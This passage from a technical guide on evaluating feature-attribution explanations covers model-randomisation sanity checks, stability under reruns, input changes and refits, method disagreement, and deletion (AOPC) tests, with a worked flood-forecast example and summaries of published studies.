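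Handwritten digits are an extreme case, because nearly 80% of the pixels are black, the same as the usual baseline. Sundararajan and Taly found that two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 once both have zeros in the same half of their positions. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and randomised networks' unsigned scores dropped to about 0.4. When they kept the scores' signs, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included.

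The remaining 0.4 comes from the multiplier in Integrated Gradients, which is the distance each input has moved from its baseline and is the same in every model. Sundararajan and Taly simulated random slopes with the same multiplier and got 0.424. The effect would be larger in the flood model on a very cold night, with T = −14, when temperature would have the largest score in absolute value in more than nine out of ten random models. The method would then give much the same result as the program that ranks inputs by how far they have moved.

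*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) tested Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplier. On images, the maps without it soon looked random as the weights changed, while the maps with it kept the structure of the picture. On film reviews, both versions changed, and their typical similarity to the original was close to zero. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and adding up the scores for those numbers lets positive and negative scores cancel, so little of the input's structure remains. The paper recommends looking at explanations with and without the multiplier.

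For a numerical forecast with signed scores, the main comparison should keep the signs and leave out any input that equals its baseline. If the duty officer's screen shows only the lengths of the bars, people will act on unsigned scores, so the analyst should test those too, with the size of each input's change as a control.

### When randomisation leaves part of the model intact

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) analysed a different problem with the top-down cascade in detail in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. While the cascade is under way, the lower layers still hold their learned weights. If those layers do not respond to some part of the picture, no weights in the layers above can make the output depend on it. A faithful explanation should therefore give that part a score near zero both before and after randomisation. In one experiment, they randomised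 an image classifier above its twelfth layer, and the areas of lake and grass that were irrelevant to the trained network stayed irrelevant.

Strong signals also tend to remain strong. Binder and colleagues prove that when the signals in one group are at least K times as large as those in another, the weaker group rarely contributes more to the next unit under random weights. For two groups with the same number of signals and K = 10, their formula gives a probability of about 3%.

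Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer and add it back later. When the researchers randomised one layer of ResNet-34, a network with many skip connections, its outputs still correlated with the originals. The explanations therefore should not have changed much, and they didn't.

Forecasting models often work in a similar way, by adding a learned correction to a current reading. The flood formula can be written like this without changing any forecast:

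f = U + (0.2 − 0.1U + 0.6RS + 0.05T)

Suppose the analyst randomises only the three input weights in the bracket, and draws −0.3, 0.1 and 0.7 again. The upstream level now scores 0.7 instead of −0.3, because the copied reading still contributes 1. The correlation with the trained model's explanation rises from 0.64 to 0.99. This is not a failure of the method, because the upstream level still matters and the explanation correctly shows that. Binder and colleagues suggest testing only the part of the explanation that does not pass through the skip connection, but admit that this is hard in general.

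The problem remains even if the analyst checks that the model's accuracy has collapsed. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) randomised two ImageNet classifiers layer by layer, both from the top down and from the bottom up. Accuracy fell to chance after the first layer in both cases, but the explanations changed faster from the bottom up. Even the Guided Backpropagation explanations changed, though they had seemed almost unaffected from the top down. Both directions end with the same fully random network, so the simplest remedy is to randomise every layer and compare only the explanations from before and after. For a model with a copied reading, the analyst should also check in step 3 whether the random copy's forecasts still rise and fall with the original's.

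### Whether the test can rank methods

It is tempting to go further and treat the method whose explanations change most as the best. Binder and colleagues show why this doesn't work. Researchers often compare explanations of pictures with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which for two patches A and B is

SSIM = [(2μₐμᵦ + C₁)/(μₐ² + μᵦ² + C₁)] × [(2σₐᵦ + C₂)/(σₐ² + σᵦ² + C₂)]

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σₐᵦ the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the patches are unrelated, σₐᵦ is 0 and the second factor becomes C₂/(σₐ² + σᵦ² + C₂), which is close to 0 when the variances are much larger than C₂. Binder and colleagues prove that, for given means and non-negative covariance, zero covariance minimises the expected SSIM. A random number generator would therefore score almost perfectly on the randomisation test. Gradients in deep networks are noisy,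 so they score better on it for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with one that alters the picture instead of the model. Using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three classifiers, they blurred the 30 regions that each method ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's output fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on this blurring test, although it does worse than all three when the model is randomised.

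This is good evidence that the two tests measure different things, but weaker evidence that Guided Backpropagation is faithful. Blurring removes the most detail at edges, so an edge detector might also do well. Running one as a control would help settle this. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that damaged pictures are implausible inputs and that different kinds of damage give different results. They conclude that randomisation can show whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank two methods that both respond.

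Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the ranking. Their Smooth version reduces the advantage of noise by averaging each explanation over N slightly altered copies of the input before comparing:

q = ρ( (1/N) Σ e(x + ηᵢ), (1/N) Σ ê(x + ηᵢ) )

where e and ê are the explanations from the trained and randomised models, ηᵢ is a small random change to the input x, and ρ is the measure of similarity. They recommend N = 50. Averaging made the gradient-based methods look worse, as Binder's argument predicts. But the largest gap between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on the other, so most of it remained.

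The Efficient version doesn't compare the two explanations directly. It measures how much more disordered the explanation becomes when the whole model is random:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e))/ξ(e), with ξ = −Σ p ln p

To calculate ξ, the analyst sorts the scores into bins by value (the researchers used 100) and takes p as the share of scores in each bin. A positive q means that the explanation has become more disordered, which the researchers expect of a faithful method. This version needs only two explanations per input, and it ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient-based methods, reversing the 2018 result. No method ranked best on every network and dataset.

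The Efficient version is no use for the flood model. Each column of the table has one tied pair and two other values, so with narrow enough bins ξ is 1.04 for both and q is 0. Almost every random draw gives the same result. Even with many inputs, q would be 0 if the random model gave the same scores to completely different inputs, because the bins record only the values.

Hedström and colleagues then checked how reliable the three versions were by testing whether their results stayed steady under small disturbances and changed under large ones. The Efficient version was best in nine of 16 comparisons, the Smooth version in seven and the original in none. But the highest score was only 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. Meaningless random scores, included as a control, did not always rank last, even under the Efficient version.

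The choice of task also affects the result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that in a picture of a single digit, the map should highlight the digit, but a random network is likely to respond to the digit too. Similar maps from the trained and random networks are therefore not evidence against the method. They built tasks in which the correct region would differ from the region a random network responds to. In one, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the correct label. The random network's maps covered both halves, but the trained network's maps covered only the espresso, whether they were made with Guided Backpropagation or the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

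A flood centre can use the same idea when it chooses past forecasts for testing the explanation. On most flood nights, the upstream level is far from normal and also has the most influence on the forecast, so an explanation that only tracked how unusual each input was would look right. The test set should therefore include nights when the most unusual input has little influence, such as a severe cold spell with a modest rise in the river.

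That leaves the test as a pass or fail. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) uses it this way for a classifier of birds and aircraft. It re-initialised the part of the model that represents each class, and accuracy on the birds fell from 92.0% to 1.5% while the rank correlation between explanations fell from 1 to 0. Most results are less clear. Hedström and colleagues found that the explanations from every method they tested changed to some degree, so they passed all the methods, including Guided Backpropagation. The test plan should therefore set how much change is enough. A reasonable pass mark would require the trained and random models' explanations to be much less alike than explanations from two runs on the trained model, and no more alike than explanations from different random models.

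### Reading a failure and a pass

A method that fails this test cannot support the claim that rain drove tonight's forecast because of something the model had learned. The centre should stop presenting the method's explanations as evidence about the model, however sensible they look. The forecast may still be right, and any particular explanation could be right by luck. Adebayo and colleagues add that such an explanation may reveal something about the model's architecture, but duty officers seldom want to know about that.

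Before rejecting a method, the analyst should rule out a fault in the test. If the test used unsigned scores, a half-randomised network or a set of near-identical storms, the analyst should repeat it without that fault.

Passing the randomisation test is weaker evidence than failing it. Sarpong and Commey call randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, and explanations by example show why. Some systems justify a prediction by pointing to similar cases in the training data, as a forecaster might compare tonight's weather to a particular storm from ten years ago. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that the randomisation test works for any type of explanation, given a suitable measure of similarity. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, applied it to 14 ways of choosing the similar cases. Those that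 compared only the inputs failed, as they should. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training case affected the prediction, passed. Yet the case they ranked first belonged to the predicted class only 37% of the time on average, which would puzzle most users.

An explanation can also depend on the weights and still be wrong about them. Suppose a software fault reversed the sign of every attribution, so that the upstream level appeared to lower tonight's forecast by 0.9 metres. The fault would also reverse the attributions for the random models, so the correlation in the worked example would still be 0.64, and drawing more random models would not reveal the fault. To find it, someone would have to set the upstream level back to normal and see which way the forecast moved.

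## Checking stability under reruns, small input changes and refits

An explanation that depends on what the model learned can still change when an analyst computes it again. Researchers use "instability" for at least four situations: the explanation changes when an analyst reruns the same software on the same forecast with a new random seed, changes the inputs by no more than the instruments' error, refits the model, or switches to a different baseline or explanation method. A remedy for one can be useless for another. A rerun should change nothing that matters, and a small input change should usually have little effect. But refitting produces a different model, and switching the baseline changes the question being answered, so a changed explanation may be correct in those cases.

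### Rerunning the explanation

For a rerun, the analyst keeps the model, inputs, baseline and settings fixed, changes only the explanation software's random seed, and compares every pair of runs. If people will see a short list of drivers, the natural measure is the overlap between the top k inputs:

overlap = |A ∩ B|/k

where A and B are the sets of k inputs with the largest absolute scores in the two runs. Some researchers prefer the Jaccard distance, 1 − |A ∩ B|/|A ∪ B|, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. If two runs share two of their top three inputs, the overlap is 0.67 and the Jaccard distance is 0.5.

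When software estimates tonight's Shapley values from ten random orders, the upstream level does not rank first if rain comes after soil wetness, or soil wetness after rain, in at least eight of them. That happens in 11% of runs, and the top-ranked input differs between two runs 20% of the time. If the test plan required the upstream level to rank first in at least 19 of 20 reruns, the claim would pass only about one time in three. With 100 orders per run, it would almost always pass.

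Using more orders will not settle which input ranks second, because rain and soil wetness have equal exact scores. Even with 1,000 orders, the top two inputs differ between runs nearly half the time, although rain's score changes by only about two centimetres on average. An analyst would therefore call the explanation stable based on its scores but unstable based on its top-two list. Reporting a tie or grouping the two inputs avoids the problem.

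When reruns disagree, the cause is error in the estimate, because the model has not changed. More sampling usually reduces this error. Fixing the seed makes every run return the same estimate but does not reduce its error.

### How far SHAP explanations change on a fixed model

SHAP is a widely used family of software for estimating Shapley values. It fills in missing inputs with values from a sample of past records, called the background. When there are too many subsets of inputs to try them all, it tries only some. Both steps can introduce randomness.

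Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much this matters on four public datasets. German Credit and Give Me Some Credit cover borrowers, Diabetes covers patients, and ACS Income covers earnings in Virginia. On each dataset, they trained a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees, a simple neural network and an FT-Transformer, which is a larger neural network for tabular data. Each explanation used 100 background records, a common size in SHAP's tutorials.

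They used separate seeds to train the model and to choose the background. To measure rerun variation, they trained a model once and explained each test case with five background seeds, giving ten pairs of runs per case. To measure refit variation, they kept the explainer's settings fixed and changed the training seed. The separation is imperfect because the background seed does not fully control which subsets the software tries.

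With the trained FT-Transformer and the input both fixed, and background records drawn at random, they found:

| Dataset | Records | Inputs | Top three differ (pairs of runs) | Leading input differs (pairs of runs) | Leading input not the same in all five runs (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | – | – |
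| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On Give Me Some Credit, the instability goes well beyond swaps between third and fourth place. Explanations of confident predictions could also be unstable. The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet over five runs six different inputs appeared in the top three, none more than three times. Credit history ranked anywhere from third to eleventh. That applicant was an extreme case, and for the median applicant, three inputs made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

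A distance between two explanations is hard to interpret without a reference, so Hwang and colleagues built two references from random models. For rankings, they used a Mallows model, which shuffles a shared ranking and gives each result a probability proportional to q^m, where m is the number of pairs of inputs in reversed order. They tried q from 0.3 to 0.5. For scores, they used a Dirichlet distribution, which randomly divides a fixed total (here 0.4) among the inputs. They counted a pair of runs as unstable if its distance exceeded the lowest value from the relevant reference.

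They also compared whole rankings by rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to agreement near the top:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(ℓ−1) A_ℓ + p^d, summed over depths ℓ from 1 to d

Here d is the number of inputs, A_ℓ is the share of inputs common to both top-ℓ lists, and p = 1 − 1/d. On Give Me Some Credit, between 23% and 42% of pairs exceeded the reference on this measure for the decision tree and the two neural networks. When measured by the straight-line distance between scores, the share of pairs exceeding the reference rounded to 0% for every dataset and model.

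Hwang and colleagues conclude that distances between scores can hide changes in ranking. This seems right, since the tied flood inputs show the same effect, but the reference thresholds support the conclusion less than they appear to. Any change in a top-three list exceeds the threshold for lists, while the threshold for scores is lenient. For ten inputs, their formula sets the score threshold at about 0.125, but on Give Me Some Credit the explanations with random backgrounds were on average within 0.01 of one calculated from all the training records. The raw frequencies in the table are easier to interpret.

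Larger backgrounds made the top-three lists more consistent. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different lists fell from 49% with 100 records to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, using all 313 training records reduced it to practically zero. On German Credit, about 9–13% of pairs for the neural networks still differed under most sampling methods even with all 790 records, probably because 16 inputs have too many subsets to try them all.

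None of these datasets concerns weather or rivers, so a flood centre should use the procedure but not the percentages. The computing time is manageable for a single forecast. Explaining 9,000 Give Me Some Credit cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each, so 20 reruns of one explanation would take a little over three minutes. A centre that compares every forecast with the same fixed quiet day doesn't need to draw a background sample, so it avoids that source of randomness.

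### Nudging the inputs within measurement error

Gauges have errors, so tonight's true inputs may differ slightly from the recorded ones. To check whether this matters, the analyst varies the inputs within the instruments' stated errors, explains each version, and records both the forecast and the scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the result by maximum sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation anywhere within a distance r of the original input:

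maximum sensitivity = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Here e(x) is the list of scores for input x, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide by the size of the nudge to get a local Lipschitz estimate, the largest change per unit of input:

L(x) = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖/‖x′ − x‖, over all x′ near x

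Suppose the flood inputs could be wrong by up to 0.05 for upstream level, 0.2 for rain, 0.1 for soil wetness and 0.5 for temperature. The Integrated Gradients scores are 0.9U for upstream level, 0.3RS each for rain and soil wetness, and 0.05T for temperature. Within those errors, upstream level scores between 0.86 and 0.95 metres, and rain and soil wetness score between 0.49 and 0.73 each, so upstream level always ranks first. The maximum sensitivity is 0.19 metres, reached when rain and soil wetness are both at the top of their ranges and the other two inputs are at an extreme. The Lipschitz estimate is about 0.97 and comes from a smaller change in rain and soil wetness alone.

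Both measures depend on the units and would be a hundred times larger if the scores were in centimetres. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that differences in range or magnitude make such values hard to compare between explanation methods. Dividing by the size of the original explanation helps. Here, 0.19 metres is 15% of that size. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give no ideal value for their measure and use it only to compare methods.

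For a warning centre, the largest change in the explanation is better to report than the average change. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) points out that the average can look acceptable even when one particular nudge changes the explanation a great deal. The largest change is harder to find, however. Yeh and colleagues estimate it from random nudges, which can miss the worst case, while Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search for it using up to 200 trial inputs per case.

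The search found an almost invisible change to a photograph of a dog that lowered the classifier's probability for the correct breed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different explanation. On handwritten digits, LIME was the worst affected method. It fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs for random variations of the input. Some of LIME's apparent sensitivity may be rerun noise, since it draws new variations each time, and dividing that noise by a tiny input change makes it look very large. The analyst can avoid this by measuring rerun variation first, or by using the same random draws for both inputs.

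A low sensitivity is not always desirable. With the upstream level at 1, rain and soil wetness each contribute more than it does once RS exceeds 3. On a night with S = 1 and a rain reading of 2.9, the explanation attributes 0.9 metres to the upstream level and 0.87 to each of the other two. With a reading of 3.1, their shares rise to 0.93 each and they become the leading drivers. The model behaves differently on either side of RS = 3, and a faithful explanation has to show that. The useful message for a duty officer on such a night is that the three inputs contributed about equally.

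The explanation can also change for good reason when the forecast stays the same. If tonight's upstream level were 1.1 and the rain 1.85, the forecast would still be 2.25 metres, but the upstream level would account for 0.99 metres of it instead of 0.9. Before concluding that the explanation is faulty, the analyst should therefore check how much the inputs have changed and whether the model responds to each of them differently. If the inputs have barely changed and the model's response to them is the same, a large shift in the scores points to a fault in the explanation method.

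Some models change abruptly, for example at a split in a decision tree. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that the purpose of an explanation determines whether it should be stable when the model is not. Someone debugging a model needs to see every influence, including erratic ones, while someone trying to understand the phenomenon needs the influences that persist from one case to the next. A claim about what drove tonight's forecast is closer to debugging, so the explanation should change abruptly when the model does.

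### Comparing similar cases: the electricity-demand study

Small artificial changes to the inputs can create unrealistic river records. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also offer a version of their measure that uses only real cases, taking the largest ratio over past records within a set distance of the case being explained. In *Validating Explainer Methods*, Haag, Hopf and Staake (2026) proposed other rules based on real cases, designed for numerical forecasts. They tested these rules on estimates of yearly electricity use per square metre for 1,262 Irish households, made from 14 characteristics such as floor area and number of adults. They explained a boosted-tree model with SHAP and LIME, then compared the results with the scores provided by a linear regression and by an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a model that adds up a separate curve for each input.

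Their consistency rule divides the households into five groups with similar electricity use. For each input, a Fligner–Killeen test checks whether the spread of its scores differs between groups. A method's consistency is the percentage of inputs with no significant difference. Their stability rule sorts the households into k clusters of similar homes and counts the clusters h_j in which input j has the most influence. With p inputs and one leading input per cluster, it comes to:

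stability = 1 − [(1/p) Σ (k/(k − 1)) × (h_j/k) × (1 − h_j/k)]/[(1/p) × (1 − 1/p)]

They averaged this over values of k from 2 to 50.

| Method | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100% | 0.697 |
| EBM | 92.9% | 0.716 |
| LIME | 85.7% | 0.634 |
| Linear regression | 14.3% | 0.660 |

The study fills a gap, since most earlier rules were for classification, but neither of its rules measures quite what its name suggests. The consistency test measures only spread, so an input that raises the forecast in one group and lowers it in another could still pass. A small sample also makes the test easier to pass, because differences are harder to detect. The linear regression scored worst even though its scores follow exactly from its formula.

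The stability rule gives a higher score when a method ranks the same input first in every cluster, although the clusters contain different kinds of home. Suppose a flood centre sorted its records into two clusters, and the upstream level was the leading input in one and rain in the other. With four inputs, the formula would give −0.33 even if the explanation was right for both clusters. For a centre with varied floods, comparing explanations within each cluster would be more informative.

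### Training the model again

For a refit check, the analyst trains the same kind of model with a new seed or a new sample of the records, and keeps only the refits that forecast about as well as the original on nights held back from training. The analyst then explains the same forecast with the same baseline and compares the rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ²/(n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between input i's ranks in the two lists and n is the number of inputs. The formula assumes no ties. With ties, the analyst gives tied inputs their average rank and calculates the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

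Suppose a refit of the flood model gives f = 0.2 + 0.5U + 0.8RS + 0.05T.

| | Model in use | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream level U | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Rain R | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Soil wetness S | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Temperature T | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Forecast (metres) | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The forecast is unchanged, but a different input now ranks first. The rank correlation is 0.33. The overlap is 0 for the top input and 1 for the top three, so the rankings can appear to disagree completely or agree completely depending on k, the number of top inputs compared. In both models, rain with soil wetness raised the forecast more than any other group, as the example test plan claimed.

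As with the two river readings, each explanation is faithful to its own model, so the centre can name the upstream level as the largest single driver only for the model in use. The two models give the same forecast whenever RS = 2U, so their accuracy would be nearly the same if most of the training storms came close to that. But if an upstream dam released water on a night with no rain and normal temperature, so that U = 2, one model would forecast 2.0 metres and the other 1.2. When refits disagree about the drivers, the analyst should look for cases like this, where their forecasts would also diverge.

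Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) investigates which parts of training cause it. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. It may also use dropout, which switches off random units to prevent overfitting. The researchers trained pools of 100 networks in which only one of these three sources of randomness varied, and another pool in which all three did.

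They used three tabular datasets and two small-image datasets, and kept networks whose accuracy was within a set margin (from 0.1 to 3 percentage points) of the best in the pool. When two networks gave the same answer to the same case, they compared the top 5% to 25% of inputs for each network. On the tabular data, varying the starting weights generally produced the lowest overlap, about as low as varying everything at once. Varying the data order or dropout left the explanations more alike. These differences were weaker on images, but the researchers used a different kind of network for those, so they could not tell whether the data or the network was responsible. Trends were similar across four attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients.

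A centre that retrains its flood model with only the data order changed could therefore find that its explanations are stable when new starting weights would change them. It should vary at least the starting weights, and preferably everything that would vary in an ordinary retraining. Counting the accurate models is no substitute for measuring how much they disagree. In the tabular experiments, varying the starting weights left fewer networks close to the best accuracy, but those networks disagreed more about both predictions and explanations. Apicella and colleagues recommend that anyone who averages explanations over several models also report how much the explanations vary, for instance by stating how often each input ranks in the top k.

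Hwang and colleagues found that refits generally changed SHAP explanations more than reruns did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. A centre with only a few dozen recorded floods is probably closer to the small datasets, even if it has decades of hourly readings, because most of those readings come from quiet days.

### Changing the baseline or the method

To compare methods, the analyst applies each one to the same model and forecast, with enough samples to make rerun noise small. For tonight's flood forecast, four reasonable choices give four different lists:

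| Method | U | R | S | T | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at tonight's values | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.05 | Soil wetness |
| Slope times input | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.05 | Rain and soil wetness |
| Integrated Gradients, quiet-day baseline | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.05 | Upstream level |
| Integrated Gradients, wet-soil baseline | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.05 | Rain |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. Someone deciding which gauge to recalibrate might want the slope, while someone explaining why tonight is worse than usual would want Integrated Gradients with the quiet-day baseline.

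Such disagreements are common in practice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order and their signs, but nearly all thought the scores were not comparable between methods. The researchers based three measures on these concerns. Feature agreement is the top-k overlap, rank agreement counts only shared inputs with the same rank, and sign agreement counts only shared inputs with the same sign.

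The researchers compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. On a neural network trained on the records of criminal defendants, with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in multiple cases. On a news classifier, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. Rerun noise is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, because the researchers either checked that more samples would not significantly change the explanations or used far more samples than usual.

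Much of the disagreement was between methods that calculate different kinds of quantity. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Agreement also depended on the size of the units being scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on whole regions of a photograph, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 on individual pixels.

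When two methods disagree, the question "what drove the forecast?" was too vague, and the analyst has to go back to the claim and choose the method and baseline that match it. The disagreement alone does not show that either method has failed. Many people choose between methods on other grounds. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave for preferring one concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation fit their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered such conflicts at work, only 14% suggested measuring faithfulness.

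Taking a vote among explanation methods would not solve the problem. Sarpong and Commey point out that some methods with different names calculate the same quantity, as Kernel SHAP and exact Shapley values do with matching settings, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models partly to make explanation methods agree. That may make a model easier to work with, but two methods that agree because of this training could still both misdescribe it.

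### Why a stable explanation can still be false

A program that printed tonight's four scores every night, whatever the weather, would give the same result on every rerun. Its maximum sensitivity would be 0, and refitting the model would not change its output. Yeh and colleagues note that a constant explanation scores best on any measure of sensitivity. The program that ranks inputs by how far they have moved from their quiet-day values would also be perfectly stable under reruns and refits, because it doesn't use the model. A centre that chose the most stable method would therefore choose either program over Integrated Gradients. Running both as controls shows this problem before anyone cites a stability score as evidence of faithfulness.

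The SHAP reruns include a less artificial example. Choosing the background with K-Means, which summarises the training records by 100 representative points, greatly reduced the variation between runs. But when Hwang and colleagues compared explanations of the Give Me Some Credit decision tree with those based on all the training records, the top three inputs differed 89% of the time with K-Means and 6% with a random background. The K-Means explanations are therefore a poor guide to the comparison with the borrowers in the records, though they may be accurate about the comparison with the 100 points.

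Stability and faithfulness can still improve together. Yeh and colleagues averaged explanations over small random changes to the input, which in most cases made the explanations less sensitive and better at predicting how the model's output would respond to larger changes. They stress that the smoothing must be limited. Averaging over ever more distant nights would eventually produce the same list for every forecast.

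*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, describes an attack that makes a classifier give a chosen wrong answer while its explanation stays consistent with a chosen reference. The attack worked across several datasets and explanation methods. Ordinary gauge errors are unlikely to have such a precise effect, so the result is little guide to how often explanations mislead without tampering. But if an outsider could tamper with a river gauge's data feed, a familiar-looking explanation would not be evidence that the readings, or the forecast based on them, were sound.

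## Deleting the named inputs to see whether the forecast moves

If the explanation is right that the upstream level added 0.9 metres, the forecast should fall by 0.9 metres when someone sets the upstream reading back to normal and runs the model again. A deletion test checks this. Because it compares the explanation with the model's behaviour, it can catch faults that randomisation and reruns miss, such as the software fault that reversed every sign.

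Researchers first used the test on pictures. In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues blanked out pixels in the order an explanation ranked them and measured how quickly a classifier lost confidence in its answer. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) extend the idea to numerical outputs in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*. They point out that a classifier's confidence usually falls towards zero as pixels disappear, while a numerical forecast can rise or fall and has no natural end point. Tests of numerical forecasts therefore usually measure how far each new forecast is from the original one.

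### The procedure

To test the explanation of one numerical forecast, an analyst would:

1. Take the replacement values and the number of removals, K, from the test plan.
2. Rank the inputs, or groups of inputs, by the absolute size of their scores, and keep this ranking throughout.
3. Replace the top-ranked input, run the model and record the new forecast.
4. Leave that replacement in place, replace the next input and run the model again, until K inputs are gone.
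5. Average the absolute differences between the new forecasts and the original.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the controls: random orders, the order of input size, and the explanation's own ranking reversed.

The average in step 5 is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = (1/K) × Σ |f(x) − f(x₍ₖ₎)|, for k from 1 to K

where x₍ₖ₎ is the original input with the top k entries replaced. A higher score means that the forecast moved further and sooner. "Deletion" really means replacement, since a model built for four inputs can't run on three. A language model that forecasts from news reports is more flexible, because the analyst can simply leave an article out of its prompt.

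Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik adapted the score to forecasting in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2020). They replaced deleted inputs with values drawn at random from the data, and averaged over enough draws to keep the sampling error small. Their version keeps the sign of the change and tests the inputs that raise the forecast separately from those that lower it. They tested a network that forecasts hourly electricity use on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting the ten inputs that, according to SHAP, raised the forecast most lowered it by an average of 0.114, while deleting ten inputs at random had no average effect.

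The absolute value counts both rises and falls but discards their direction. The software fault that reversed every sign would not change the ranking by absolute size, so it would not change the AOPC either. The analyst should therefore also delete each input alone and record the signed change, which should be a rise if the input supposedly lowered the forecast.

Some studies, such as *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), measure how much the forecast's error grows instead of how far the forecast moves. This requires the true outcome, so a duty officer could use it only after the flood. It also mixes the model's behaviour with its accuracy. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) note in *TIMING* that when a model relies on a misleading pattern, deleting the inputs behind it can make the model more accurate, even though the explanation was right to name them.

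### The flood forecast, one input at a time

The explanation ranks the upstream level first, then rain and soil wetness, then temperature. Setting the upstream level to its quiet-day value lowers the forecast from 2.25 metres to 1.35. Setting rain to 0 as well lowers it to 0.15. Replacing soil wetness then changes nothing, because soil wetness has no effect without rain. After each step, the forecast is 0.9, 2.1 and 2.1 metres from the original 2.25, an average of 1.70.

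| Order of removal | After one | After two | After three | AOPC (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: U, R, S | 0.90 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 1.70 |
| Best possible: R, U, S | 1.20 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 1.80 |
| Input size: R, then the rest | 1.20 | 1.48 | 1.77 | 1.48 |
| Random | 0.84 | 1.43 | 1.84 | 1.37 |
| Attribution reversed: T, S, R | 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.78 |

Rain is the largest input and the other three are tied, so the row that orders inputs by size averages over every way of breaking the tie. The random row averages over all 24 orders.

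The attribution order beats both uninformative controls and comes close to the best order. But six of the 24 orders score 1.70 or more, so a random order would do at least as well a quarter of the time. A single night with four inputs cannot give strong evidence for a ranking, so the analyst needs many nights or many more inputs.

A score of 1.70 is also hard to interpret without knowing the lowest and highest scores possible for that model. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows with toy models that these limits depend on how the model works inside, so comparing raw scores between models can mislead. The refitted flood model from the stability check, f = 0.2 + 0.5U + 0.8RS + 0.05T, is an example. Its attribution order is rain, soil wetness, upstream level, which scores 1.77, higher than the original model's 1.70. But the possible scores run from 0.85 to 1.93 for the refitted model and from 0.78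 to 1.80 for the original. On a scale where the worst order scores 0 and the best scores 1, the refitted model's explanation scores 0.85 and the original's scores 0.90.

Finding the limits is easy with four inputs, but ten inputs can be deleted in more than 3.6 million different orders, and the paper acknowledges that normalising takes a lot of computation. A centre that groups its inputs into half a dozen physical quantities can still try every order.

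### Putting the inputs back

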